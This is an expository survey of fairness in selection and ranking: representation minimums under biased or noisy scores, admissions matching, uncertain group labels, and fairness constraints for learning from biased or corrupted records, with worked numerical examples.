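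The second experiment did include one. It used MovieLens, a database of 20 million user ratings of 27,000 films, which also scores each film's relevance to each genre. In action, adventure, crime, war and western films, these relevance scores averaged at least twice as high for films with male leads as for the rest, though users' ratings of the two sets differed by at most 6%. The researchers selected 50 to 200 films by relevance and judged each selection by its average user rating. In 14 of the 31 possible combinations of these genres, the algorithm beat both alternatives by about 3%. It came within 1% of them in 13 and did up to 2% worse than an unconstrained selector in the other four.

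These modest gains are weak evidence for the theory. Relevance measures how much a film resembles a western, not how good it is, so a gap between relevance and ratings is not necessarily bias. An average rating also does not measure variety, which was the reason for using a submodular function.

### Several institutions, one pool

Many admissions systems fill places at several institutions at once. India's joint seat allocation, for example, places more than 50,000 engineering students a year. In such systems, an overall minimum can give a group its share of the places but leave it with the ones nobody else wanted. *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem with a model in which every institution uses the same scores. A central body takes candidates in order from the highest observed score and assigns each one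 to their favourite institution that still has room.

They track three ratios, each of which is best at 1. The representation ratio and the quality ratio are as before. The first-choice ratio compares the shares of the two groups that get their first choice. With uniform scores, equal groups and as many places as one group has members, a system with no constraint has a representation ratio of about θ and a first-choice ratio of at most about θ. Its quality ratio is about

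2/3 + 4θ / (3(1 + θ)²)

which comes to 0.96 at θ = 1/2 and falls to 2/3 under extreme bias.

Suppose each group has 1,000 members, two colleges have 500 places each, everyone prefers the first college, and θ is 1/2. The model then gives these results.

| Rule | First college (A / B) | Second college (A / B) | Representation | Quality | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 500 / 0 | 167 / 333 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0 |
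| 500 from group B overall | 500 / 0 | 0 / 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 250 from group B at each college | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The overall minimum admits the right 1,000 people. But the central body still uses the biased scores to decide who chooses first, and on those scores everyone admitted from group A ranks above everyone admitted from group B. The colleges end up completely segregated, even though the admitted group as a whole gets a perfect score on both representation and quality.

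A minimum at each college fixes this, though the second college may object. With no minimum, the second college gets many of group B's strongest candidates because the first college has turned them away, and the true scores of its intake total about 347. The overall minimum raises that total to 375. With a minimum at each college, the first college gets the best 500 people and the second college's total drops to about 313. The quality ratio doesn't reflect this shift, because in the model a candidate is equally valuable at every college.

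Celis and colleagues implement the rule by running the allocation separately for each group, with each institution setting aside a proportional share of its places. Bias then has no effect, because people compete only within their own group. All three ratios approach 1 in large pools for any distribution of scores or preferences, provided both groups have the same distributions.

They also tried the rules on the 2009 IIT entrance-exam marks, using 33 of the most sought-after courses. The data didn't include students' preferences, so they simulated these as random variations on a common ranking. With a minimum for each course, the first-choice ratio was at least 0.9, whether they divided students by gender or by official birth category. With one overall minimum, it never exceeded 0.5. When students largely agreed about which courses were best, the overall minimum was no better for preferences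 than no minimum.

The advantage of a proportional minimum at every institution shrinks when the groups prefer different institutions, as when Black students in the United States are more likely than others to put a historically Black college first. The minimum may then keep members of one group out of a college that few in the other group want. In a simulation with five institutions and θ = 1/4, the first-choice ratio under this rule stayed above 0.9 when both groups had the same typical ranking, but fell to about 0.75 at some levels of disagreement. The overall minimum still did worse, with a ratio of at most 0.3 when the groups agreed and at most 0.7 when they didn't.

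### When institutions judge separately

Institutions that run their own admissions may each make a biased judgement of the same person. *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* considers two institutions, and all candidates prefer the first. The first judges candidates on one attribute, and the second on a mixture of that attribute and another. Both multiply group B's scores by θ. The second institution gives the shared attribute a weight of γ, which ranges from 0, where the two evaluations are independent, to 1, where they are identical.

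Suppose again that each group has 1,000 members and each institution has 500 places, but the bias is milder (θ = 0.8). The first institution takes 333 people from group A and 167 from group B. If the second uses the same scores, it takes 222 from group A and 278 from group B, because the first left behind more of group B's strong candidates. This partly makes up for the bias, and the overall representation ratio is 0.8. If the second institution's evaluation is independent, group B's remaining candidates have no such advantage, and their scores are marked down again. The second institution then takes 276 from group A and 224 from group B, and the ratio falls to 0.64. With about this many places, the ratio is roughly θ when the evaluations are identical and θ² when they are independent.

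The difference is much greater when places are scarce. If each institution's capacity is only 5% of one group's size and θ is 0.95, the representation ratio is about 0.35 with identical evaluations and about 0.013 with independent ones, where a 5% bias leaves group B with almost no places.

The paper considers two remedies, reducing the bias and making the evaluations more alike. Making the evaluations more alike never lowers the representation ratio when each institution's capacity is less than half the size of one group and the bias is mild enough for the first institution to admit some of group B. Under stronger bias, it sometimes lowers the ratio. Making the evaluations more alike also means losing whatever the second institution learns from its own evaluation, and a ratio of selection rates doesn't measure that loss.

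The paper doesn't study minimums, but under its model they would probably work here too. If each institution reserved a proportional share of its places for each group, θ would drop out of every comparison, and two groups with the same true scores would do equally well however much their evaluations differed. The institutions could do this independently, whereas an overall minimum would require coordination. It is less clear that reserving places this way would also maximise quality, because a candidate may now be worth more to one institution than to the other. Celis and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't directly extend to that case, since a stable matching may not give both near-optimal quality and equal access to first choices.

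## What if the assumption about the bias is wrong?

The recovery results assume that the selector marks group B down and that the two groups have the same true scores. A committee can't tell from a list of scores whether either assumption is true. Suppose it has two places to fill, and the candidates' observed scores are 10 and 8 in group A and 5 and 4 in group B. At least two situations could produce these scores.

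| Situation | Group B's true scores | True total, no minimum | True total, minimum of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias halves group B's scores (θ = 1/2) | 10 and 8 | 18 | 20 |
| No bias (θ = 1) | 5 and 4 | 18 | 15 |

Reserving the place gains 2 points in the first situation and loses 3 in the second. The scores are the same in both, so the committee can't use them to tell which situation it is in. A larger pool wouldn't help. If group B's observed scores were half of group A's across thousands of applicants, a θ of 1/2 would explain the gap just as well as a real difference.

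The committee's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks bias is. If these are the only two possibilities, it should reserve the place if it thinks the chance of bias is above 60%. The bias could also fall between the two. The exchange helps only if the true score of group B's best candidate, 5/θ, is above 8, so θ has to be below 0.625. At θ = 2/3, the bias is fairly severe, but that candidate's true score is 7.5, so reserving the place still lowers the total by half a point.

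### Two worldviews

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that such a belief has to come from outside the data. They distinguish the qualities a decision maker cares about from the measurements of those qualities and from the decisions that follow. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so anyone who wants to prove that a procedure is fair must assume something about them. Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions, which they call worldviews:

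- "What you see is what you get": the measurements are accurate, so two people who look similar really are similar.
- "We're all equal": the groups have almost the same distribution of true qualities, so a gap between their measurements comes from the measuring.

In the example, the first worldview supports taking the 10 and the 8, and the second supports reserving a place. The usual argument for a proportional minimum depends on the second. But both worldviews can be false, because observed scores may understate a group's true scores even when those true scores are lower on average, as in the example at θ = 2/3. Friedler and colleagues observe that people who suspect bias often assume the groups are equal anyway, because they have no other information about the true qualities.

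Suppose group A does have higher true scores, but bias exaggerates the gap. If the selector picks both groups at the same rate, some members of group A lose places to people with lower true scores. If the selector goes by the observed scores, some members of group B lose places because of the bias. The right minimum for group B would lie between these two outcomes, but to set it the selector would have to know how much of the gap is real.

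"We're all equal" can also mean that a selector should treat the groups as equal even if they differ, because the difference comes from circumstances people didn't choose, such as a poor local school. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both meanings, since the mathematics is the same. But the distinction matters for the argument from correction. A college that wants the students with the most innate potential can regard marks lowered by bad schooling as biased, while one that wants the students who will do best in next year's exams may not, because bad schooling could lower those results too. The same minimum might then raise the total true score under the first college's definition and lower it under the second's.

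Evidence about how the scores come about can make one worldview more plausible. Friedler and colleagues cite research that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, function differently for African American students. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example from criminal justice. If police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, arrest records will overstate how often that group reoffends. Such evidence can show that a measurement is biased, but rarely by how much.

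### How the people selected perform later

A selector can learn more from how the people selected go on to perform, and the most useful comparison is between those who only just got in. Suppose a college admits everyone with an observed score of at least 50. Under a uniform markdown, the weakest person admitted from group A has a true score of 50, and the weakest from group B has 50/θ, which is 62.5 if θ is 0.8. If group B's borderline students go on to do better than group A's, the scores probably understate group B's ability. The grades of women at the IITs are roughly this kind of evidence, though they are averages for all women there, not only borderline admits.

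In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of two biased departments, group B's hires are on average 1.3 points better than group A's at the less biased department, but only 0.6 points better at the more biased one. An auditor who took a bigger gap as a sign of more bias would rank the departments in the wrong order.

The managers who rate performance may also share the original bias, and the evidence is missing where the bias is worst. In the two-place example, the committee always picks the candidates it scores 10 and 8, so it never finds out how good the candidate it scores 5 is.

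### Estimating the bias from past hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan's method needs only a record of whom a firm hired. Suppose the firm hires one person at a time, always the candidate with the highest observed score. If group B has α times as many applicants as group A and there is no bias, the odds that a hire comes from group B are α to 1. Under a power law with parameter δ, bias reduces those odds to αθ<sup>1+δ</sup> to 1. Let *h*<sub>A</sub> and *h*<sub>B</sub> be the number of past hires from each group. The most likely value of θ is the one that makes the predicted odds equal the actual ones:

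θ = (*h*<sub>B</sub> / (α × *h*<sub>A</sub>))<sup>1/(1+δ)</sup>

If the mix of applicants changes over time, the estimate is the value of θ at which the expected number of hires from group B equals the actual number.

Suppose the groups are equal in size and 4 of the last 20 hires came from group B. With δ = 1, the estimate of the bias is 0.50. It falls to 0.40 with δ = 0.5 and rises to 0.71 with δ = 3, so an employer who doesn't know δ can't tell how severe the bias is.

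The employer may still be able to decide whether to use the Rooney Rule. Combining this estimate with the threshold function φ shows that, with equal groups and two places, the rule raises expected quality if group B's long-run share of hires is below a cut-off that hardly depends on δ: about 22% when δ = 0.5 and about 23% when δ is 1 or 3.

However, twenty hires are far too few to apply it. If 4 of the 20 hires are from group B, a 95% confidence interval for the group's long-run share runs from about 6% to 44%. With δ = 1, θ could then be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.88, and the rule helps at one end of this range and does harm at the other.

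More hires would narrow the range but wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the formula assumes both groups' true scores follow the same power law. If group B's true scores were half as high as group A's and the committee were unbiased, the firm would have the same hiring history, and the formula would still give a θ of 1/2. So the method can measure the bias if we assume the groups are equal, but it can't test that assumption.

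### Trying out different minimums

The committee can distinguish the two situations by reserving a place once and seeing whether the candidate with a score of 5 performs like a 5 or a 10. If it considers the two situations equally likely, this trial loses half a point on average. Afterwards, the committee can keep the minimum only if it helped, which gains an average of 1 point per round and makes up for the loss by the second round.

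Performance is harder to measure in real jobs, so a real experiment would need many rounds of hiring. A large employer could choose at random which vacancies have a representation minimum, then compare how the people hired with and without it perform later.

An experiment can also show how high the minimum should be, without assuming that the groups are equal. In a large selection, the minimum is about right when the weakest people selected from each group are equally good. The earlier example had 500 candidates from each group, uniform true scores, 100 places and a θ of 1/2. With a minimum of 25, the weakest person selected from group B has a true score of about 0.95 and the weakest from group A about 0.85, so the minimum should go up. At 50, both are at about 0.90. At 75, the gap is reversed, so the minimum should come down. An organisation can adjust its minimum in this way over several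 rounds, as long as its scores rank the members of group B correctly.

### When one group's scores are only less precise

Group B's scores may be right on average but less precise. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* studies this case. It assumes that both groups' true scores follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve. Each observed score is the true score plus a random error that averages zero, and the errors are larger in group B. This may be because evaluators have less experience with the group or because its members' test results vary more from day to day. The paper calls this difference in precision "implicit variance" because the selector doesn't know about it.

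In the paper's main example, 40% of candidates belong to group B. True scores average 1, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 3 for group B and 0.2 for group A. The model's formulas give the following results for three selectors. The first ignores group membership, the second picks both groups at the same rate, and the third adjusts for the known noise level in each group's scores.

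| Share of candidates selected | Selector | Selected from group B | Selected from group A | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignores group | 23% | 1% | 1.57 |
| 10% | Demographic parity | 10% | 10% | 2.25 |
| 10% | Adjusts for noise | 0.1% | 17% | 2.47 |
| 80% | Ignores group | 66% | 90% | 1.19 |
| 80% | Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 80% | Adjusts for noise | 95% | 70% | 1.27 |

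When places are scarce, the selector who ignores group takes far too many people from group B. Large errors in group B's scores produce many very high scores, most of which are due to luck. If someone in group A scores 3 points above the average, their true score is probably about 2.9 above it. For someone in group B with the same score, the best guess is only 0.3 above it.

When most candidates get in, the same errors hurt group B by pushing many of its decent candidates below the cut-off. The two effects balance when the selector takes exactly half the candidates. The paper proves that this pattern holds for any amount of noise, as long as one group has more noise than the other.

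Parity raises quality in both halves of the table because it moves the selection towards the best mix. When places are scarce, the best selection rule would admit members of group B only if they scored 9.6 times as far above the average as members of group A. Under parity they need to score only 3.1 times as far above it, which is too lenient on group B but much better than using the same cut-off for everyone. The paper proves that parity increases the average true score at every selection rate except one-half, where it changes nothing. The weaker four-fifths rule, a US guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's, never lowers quality in this model.

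This correction differs from the one needed for a uniform markdown. When 10% of candidates get in, a minimum for group B has no effect, because the group is already over-represented. Parity works here by reserving places for group A. If the noisier group is a disadvantaged minority, the argument from quality is then an argument for selecting fewer of its members.

### Noise and bias together

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, extend the model by allowing a fixed deduction from one group's scores. Let *b* be the deduction from group B, and let *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> be the standard deviations of the two groups' observed scores. If the true scores have the same distribution, a selector who ignores group over-selects group B whenever the share of candidates selected is below

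Φ(−*b* / (*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. In the example, *s*<sub>B</sub> is 3.16 and *s*<sub>A</sub> is 1.02. With no deduction, the formula gives 50%, as before. With a deduction of 1 point, which is as large as the standard deviation of true scores, it gives 32%.

When the selector admits 10% of candidates, it takes 19% of group B and only 4% of group A, even though it marks group B down. The deduction raises the average true score of those selected from 1.57 to 1.85, because it removes some candidates who scored high by luck. An organisation that checked for bias by comparing selection rates would conclude that its selection favoured group B.

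### When parity lowers quality

The proof that parity always helps depends on normal distributions, equal groups and a single stage of selection. If true scores follow a power law instead, parity can do harm, though very little. In simulations with a fairly thin-tailed power law, parity lowered the average true score by at most 0.1%, at selection rates between about 30% and 50%. When places were scarce, it raised the average by up to 40%.

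Real differences between groups matter more. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* uses the 2009 IIT entrance-exam marks as true scores and adds artificial errors one to ten times as large for women as for men. Parity raised the average mark of those selected by up to about 30% when women's scores were much noisier and few candidates got in. It lowered the average by about 2% when the errors were similar for men and women, because more men than women had very high marks. The paper concludes that parity helps if the difference in noise outweighs the difference in true scores.

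The result also changes if there is an interview. In the two-stage version of the model, the selector shortlists candidates using noisy scores, then learns their true scores and hires the best. Parity on the shortlist raises the quality of hires if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of jobs, or if it includes more than half the candidates. Between these lengths, it can lower quality. When the selector hired 10% of candidates, parity helped for shortlists of up to about 20% of candidates and did slight harm between 20% and 50%. Across the paper's settings, the gains in quality reached 40% and the losses never exceeded 2%.

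The harm probably arises because an interview makes it safer to take a chance on someone. A few of the high scorers in group B really are excellent, and the interview lets the selector find them and reject the rest. A longer shortlist lets the selector take more of these chances, but parity rules some of them out.

For longer shortlists, parity can also leave a wider gap between the groups' hiring rates than ignoring group membership would. Noisy scores make it hard to identify group B's best candidates, so fewer of the group's shortlisted candidates pass the interview.

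### Selectors who already adjust for noise

Some selectors allow for noise. The economist Edmund Phelps described such an employer in a theory of racial wage gaps. If test scores are less reliable for a worker's group, the employer gives that worker's score less weight and assumes the worker is closer to average. Among workers with high scores, those from the group with noisier scores then earn less, even though the groups are equally productive.

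Emelianov and colleagues compare this selector with the one who ignores group. When places are scarce, the selector who adjusts takes fewer people from the noisier group than parity requires, while the one who ignores group takes more. In the table, the selector who adjusts admits only one in a thousand members of group B. A minimum for group B would have a large effect, but it couldn't raise expected quality, because this selector already makes the best possible use of the scores. Parity would lower the average true score from 2.47 to 2.25. Emelianov and colleagues prove an upper limit on this kind of loss.

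They therefore advise policymakers to find out which selector is in use before recommending a rule. They add that this should be fairly easy, because only one of the two uses group membership. That is reasonable for a written procedure or an algorithm, but less convincing for a committee, whose members may discount unfamiliar qualifications without saying so or without knowing it.

A selector who adjusts can also change how candidates behave. In *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022), candidates choose how much effort to make, and the groups may differ both in noise and in how burdensome effort is for them. Discrimination disappears if the groups are the same in both respects.

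This suggests reducing the noise directly. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) compares that approach with affirmative action for a lender. At every cut-off, a higher share of loans was repaid when the lender got better information about applicants than when it used affirmative action. Better information also raised the approval rate among creditworthy applicants from the group with lower average scores, while leaving the other group's rate about the same. Affirmative action raised the lower-scoring group's rate modestly and lowered the other group's. The comparison doesn't settle what an employer should do, since better information costs money and may not exist.

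### When the records of who belongs to group B are wrong

A minimum also relies on knowing who is in group B, which organisations often have to guess. Mehrotra and Celis (2021), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, note that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimates borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses when it checks lenders, and that job platforms such as LinkedIn infer users' demographics from other data.

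Even a small error rate in the group records can make the selection much worse when the scores are biased. This example again has 500 candidates from each group, uniform true scores, 100 places, a θ of 1/2 and a minimum of 50, but the records wrongly put some members of each group in the other. The approximate results are as follows.

| Share of each group misrecorded | Places that go to group B | True total |
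|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0 | 90.0 |
| 0% | 50 | 95.0 |
| 2% | 45 | 93.9 |
| 5% | 37 | 92.3 |
| 10% | 24 | 89.7 |

When 10% of the records are wrong, the minimum does slightly worse than no minimum. The records list 500 people as group B, but 50 of them really belong to group A. The selector doesn't mark those 50 down, so they look far better than the real members of group B and take more than half of the reserved places. Most of those who take these places are weaker than the members of group A they displace.

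Mehrotra and Celis's solution is to replace each label with the probability that the person belongs to group B. The selector then requires the sum of these probabilities over the people selected to reach the minimum. The probabilities must take the score into account. In the example, nobody in group B can have an observed score above 0.5, so anyone listed as group B with a score of 0.9 must be mislabeled and should be given a probability of zero. With the right probabilities, this method raises the true total to about 93.5 even when 10% of the records are wrong, which recovers roughly 70% of the loss from bias.

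However, it loses one of the main advantages of a minimum, which is that the selector doesn't need to know θ. To calculate the probabilities, someone has to know how group B's observed scores are distributed. An organisation could learn this by checking the group membership of a sample of candidates at each score level.

Mehrotra and Celis prove that the method comes close to the required numbers in a large selection. For two groups, *k* places and any ε between 0 and 1, the true count for each group misses its limits by at most 2 + 2ε*k* with probability at least

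1 − 8 × exp(−ε²*k* / 3)

With 10,000 places and ε = 0.05, the miss is at most 1,002 places with a probability of 99.8%. With 100 places the guarantee is of almost no use, because 95% certainty requires allowing a miss of about 80 places. The theorem also guarantees an observed total at least as high as the best available with correct records. It does not bound the true total, which could still be low if the scores are biased in some other way.

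Their simulations show that the method can work with just 100 places. In one simulation, 40% of the 500 candidates belonged to a minority, and all the scores came from the same distribution. About 64% of candidates were labelled as minority, and 40% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 10% of the majority labels. The aim was to give each group half the places.

Without any rule, the minority got about 40 places, although about 64 of the people selected had a minority label. When the researchers gave 50 places to each labelled group, the number with a minority label fell to 50, and the true number of minority members fell to about 35. Selecting by probability instead came within about four places of an even split on average. A minimum of 50 would have made no difference because, according to the labels, the selection already met it.

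### The limits for rankings

Uncertain labels cause more trouble in a ranking, where the constraint applies to every prefix. Suppose the selector knows only that each candidate has an independent 50% chance of belonging to either group. Whatever order the selector chooses, the top two will come from the same group half the time. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, conclude that a useful guarantee must allow larger relative errors near the top.

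They prove how large those errors must be. Suppose a rule says that neither group may take more than half of the top *k* positions, for any *k*. In some cases, no method can guarantee with 95% confidence that both groups stay below 56 of the top 100, or below about 16 of the top 25. The necessary margin, as a fraction of *k*, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi also give a method whose margin shrinks at nearly the same rate, so in theory there is little room for improvement. But the constants in their guarantee are so large that it is vacuous until the list has tens of thousands of positions.

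In practice the method did much better than that. The researchers chose and ranked 25 of 500 candidates, using the same pattern of label errors as in the earlier simulation. When the required balance was strict, standard methods that treated the most likely label as correct gave less balanced rankings than using no constraint. The new method gave the most balanced rankings. It also did best on Google image results, even though its probabilities were badly wrong. More than 75% of the images that the software rated as 25% to 50% likely to show a man did show one.

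On a list of chess players, where the researchers guessed gender and race from names, every method did better than using no constraint. A constraint can therefore help even when some labels are wrong. But the proofs assume that each error is independent of the others, and Mehrotra and Vishnoi warn that the proofs don't cover people who deliberately misreport their group to get a reserved place.

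## Can a constraint repair a model trained on skewed records?

Many organisations decide whom to accept using a model trained on records of past applicants, and those records may be biased before the model produces any scores. Building on Kleinberg and Raghavan's work, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked in *Recovering from Biased Data* whether a fairness constraint applied during training can lead the model to the rule it would have learned from accurate records.

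### How the records go wrong

Each record describes an applicant and is labeled success or failure. Each group has a best rule, which accepts the applicants who are more likely to succeed than to fail. This rule still makes mistakes, because success also depends on things that aren't in the application. Blum and Stangl call the share of applicants it gets wrong η, which is below one half. They assume that η is the same for both groups, that the mistakes are spread evenly within each group, and that the best rules accept the same share of each group. The two groups therefore succeed equally often.

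Group A's records are accurate, but group B's can be wrong in two ways. With "under-representation bias", some of the group's successes are missing from the records. With "labelling bias", evaluators have recorded some of its successes as failures. In both cases, successes are affected at random, regardless of what the applications look like.

Blum and Stangl compare demographic parity with two constraints that use the labels:

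- Equal opportunity: the model accepts the same share of each group's successes. This share is the true positive rate.
- Equalized odds: the model also accepts the same share of each group's failures, which is the false positive rate.

The model has to satisfy the constraint on the records it learns from, since it has no others.

### An example with 3,600 applicants

Suppose each group has 1,800 past applicants and the best rule accepts half of them. Suppose also that η is 1/3, so the records include only a third of group B's successes but all of its failures.

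| Group B applicants | Real successes | Real failures | Successes on record | Failures on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 who should be accepted | 600 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| 900 who should be rejected | 300 | 600 | 100 | 600 |

Among the people who should be accepted, there are now 2 recorded successes for every 3 recorded failures. A standard learning program looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors on the records. In group B, the rule that is best on the real applicants makes 400 errors on the records, because it accepts 300 failures and rejects 100 successes. Rejecting everyone makes only 300 errors, so the program rejects all of group B. On the real applicants, this produces 900 errors instead of 600.

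Equal opportunity prevents the program from rejecting all of group B. Doing so would lower group B's true positive rate to zero, so the program would have to reject all of group A as well. That would avoid 100 errors in group B's records but add 300 in group A's. The best rule satisfies the constraint, because it accepts 600 of group A's 900 successes and 200 of the 300 that remain on record for group B, which is two-thirds in both cases. Group B's rate hasn't changed because its missing successes were lost at random.

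Blum and Stangl prove that no other rule does better. For any pair of rules that satisfies equal opportunity, some mixture of the best rules with either rejecting everyone or accepting everyone makes no more errors on the records. Errors change linearly along such a mixture, so the program only has to compare the extremes.

### Why demographic parity can fail

The best rule accepts 900 of group A's 1,800 applicants (50%) and 500 of the 1,200 group B applicants left on record (about 42%), so it violates demographic parity on the records, although it satisfies parity on the real applicants. The best way to equalise the rates under the program's objective is to reject 150 people from group A whom it should accept.

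| Constraint | Rule learned | Errors on the records | Errors on all 3,600 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best rule for A, reject all of B | 900 | 1,500 |
| Demographic parity | Too strict on A, best rule for B | 1,050 | 1,250 |
| Equal opportunity | Best rule for both | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Blum and Stangl count parity as a failure because it doesn't recover the best rule exactly, but in this example it still repairs five-sixths of the damage. Parity can also do harm. Suppose success is perfectly predictable (η = 0) and half of group B's successes are missing. An unconstrained program would learn the best rule, since nobody who should be accepted has a failure on record. With parity, it would accept 225 people from group B who should be rejected.

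A proportional minimum worked for shrunken scores because the selector calculated it from the whole pool. The markdown lowered group B's scores without removing anyone from the pool. Here the records no longer show how many people in group B deserve a place, so matching acceptance rates on those records sets the wrong target. If the program could check parity on all applicants, the best rule would pass in this example, and it would beat rejecting everyone, just as it does under equal opportunity.

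The same reasoning suggests that parity should work when labelling bias is the only problem, since that bias leaves everyone in the records. Blum and Stangl write that parity has similar limitations in this case, but the best rule still accepts half of each group on record. A later theorem by Sharma and Deshpande implies that when no records are missing, parity recovers the best rule under exactly the same condition as equal opportunity does.

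An employer may also be able to correct the unconstrained model's selections after training. If the model estimates each applicant's chance of success, it will give 40% to the people in group B who should be accepted and 14% to the rest of the group. Both figures are too low, but they are in the right order, so requiring the employer to accept at least half of group B in a new pool of applicants would select the right people.

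### The recovery conditions

Blum and Stangl's main theorem allows both kinds of bias at once, and allows group B's failures to go missing too. It uses these quantities:

- *r* is group B's share of the population.
- β<sub>pos</sub> and β<sub>neg</sub> are the shares of group B's real successes and failures that stay in the records.
- ν is the share of its surviving successes that evaluators have labelled as failures.

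Training with equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*((1 − η)β<sub>pos</sub>(1 − 2ν) − ηβ<sub>neg</sub>) > 0

and

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*((1 − η)β<sub>neg</sub> − ηβ<sub>pos</sub>(1 − 2ν)) > 0

The first inequality requires the records to contain more successes than failures among people from both groups who should be accepted. Otherwise the program rejects everyone. The second requires more recorded failures than successes among those who should be rejected. Otherwise the program accepts everyone.

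In the example, η and β<sub>pos</sub> are 1/3, β<sub>neg</sub> is 1 and ν is 0. The second inequality always holds, and the first becomes (1 − *r*)/3 − *r*/9 > 0, so recovery requires *r* < 3/4. If group B makes up 80% of the population, the constraint makes the result worse, because the program rejects both groups under equal opportunity but would at least learn the right rule for group A without it.

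A small group B weakened the case for the Rooney Rule, but it helps here because group A's accurate records then dominate the comparison. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, equal opportunity recovers the best rule however severe the bias is, as long as some of group B's successes are still recorded with the right label.

Labelling bias does more damage than missing records because each mislabelled person removes a success and adds a failure. With η = 1/3, the first inequality still holds for any *r* below 1 if half of group B's successes are missing, but if half are mislabelled as failures, it fails once group B makes up half the population.

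Equalized odds also fails when successes are mislabelled as failures. In the example, the best rule accepts a third of group A's failures. If evaluators had mislabelled half of group B's successes but left none out of the records, the same rule would accept 600 of that group's 1,350 recorded failures, or 44%. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates, so it would exclude this rule. If successes are missing but none are mislabelled, the false positive rates still match and equalized odds works as well as equal opportunity.

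Another method gives more weight to group B's recorded successes until both groups have the same proportion of successes. In the example, counting each one three times restores the original numbers. Blum and Stangl prove that this reweighting handles either bias alone but can fail when both occur. Suppose a quarter of group B should succeed, evaluators mislabel half of those successes as failures, and two-thirds of the people who should fail are missing from the records. A quarter of the remaining records are still labeled successes, so the proportions look right and the weights don't change. Equal opportunity doesn't require an estimate of the bias, just as a representation constraint doesn't require θ.

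### What the theorem assumes

The assumption that the groups have equal success rates is important. If η is 1/3 and the best rule accepts half of group A but a quarter of group B, its true positive rates are 67% and 40%. The best rule then violates equal opportunity even on perfect records, so the constraint pushes the program away from it. As with shrunken scores, the biased data can't be used to check whether the groups' success rates really are equal.

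The theorem also assumes unlimited records. If only 30 of group B's successes remained in the data, an estimated true positive rate of two-thirds would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. More records from group A wouldn't reduce that margin.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax some of the other assumptions. They prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient when η is the same for everyone. They also prove that the inequalities remain sufficient when the rate of disagreement varies between applicants, if η is replaced by its upper limit.

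For more general populations, Sharma and Deshpande consider a rule that leaves uncertain cases undecided. With a limit of 0.3, the rule makes no decision about people whose chance of success is between 30% and 70%. Under the same two inequalities, a model trained with equal opportunity on the biased records makes the same decisions as the best such rule on everyone else, provided that the best rule satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides.

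There is also a much weaker result for programs that can choose only from a restricted set of rules. It requires that the best available rule stay the best after small changes to the data, and that group B's successes and failures survive at nearly the same rate. The example is far from meeting the second condition, since a third of the successes survive and all of the failures do.

Their paper also covers bias that recurs with a strength that changes from round to round. Its formula for the number of rounds after which recovery is impossible appears to be wrong. If group B is a quarter of the population, η is 0.3 and each round may lose up to a tenth of the group's failures, the formula gives 11 rounds. However, several rounds of losing and mislabelling records have the same effect as one larger round, and for a group of this size Blum and Stangl's inequalities hold however large that round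 is. Repeated losses are still a practical problem, because each round leaves fewer of group B's successes to learn from.

### Deliberately corrupted records

The recovery results hold only if the errors follow a simple pattern. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study the opposite extreme, in which an adversary who knows the learning method replaces a randomly chosen share α of the records with anything they like. This covers sabotage and also gives a worst case for errors whose pattern is unknown.

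They prove that in some cases, with a probability of at least one half, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates exceeds that of the best available rule by at least

α / (2 × P<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B</sub> × (1 − α))

where P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the groups' shares of the population. (The gap cannot grow by more than 1.) If the adversary controls 1% of the records, the extra gap is about 2 percentage points for equal groups and 5.6 points when one group is a tenth of the population.

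More data doesn't help. The proof constructs two populations that differ only in a few rare kinds of applicant but have different best rules. The adversary adds records that make each population look like the other, so any method must go wrong on at least one of them. In a variant of this construction, the learned rule is as accurate as any available but still has an unnecessary gap of about 5 points in the second case, so an organisation that monitors only accuracy would miss the gap.

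For equal opportunity, the extra gap depends on what share of all records are successes from the smaller group. If that share is 5%, the extra gap can reach about 10 points with 1% corruption. These results apply to specially constructed sets of rules. A program that is free to accept everyone can always satisfy both constraints by doing so, but the result isn't useful.

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, found that the loss of accuracy is smaller if the program can add some randomness, ignoring its rule for a few applicants and deciding their cases by a weighted coin toss. The worst-case loss then depends on the constraint:

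| Constraint | Worst-case loss of accuracy | Effect of cutting α from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to α | 100 times smaller |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α | 10 times smaller |
| Equalized odds | Does not shrink with α | None |

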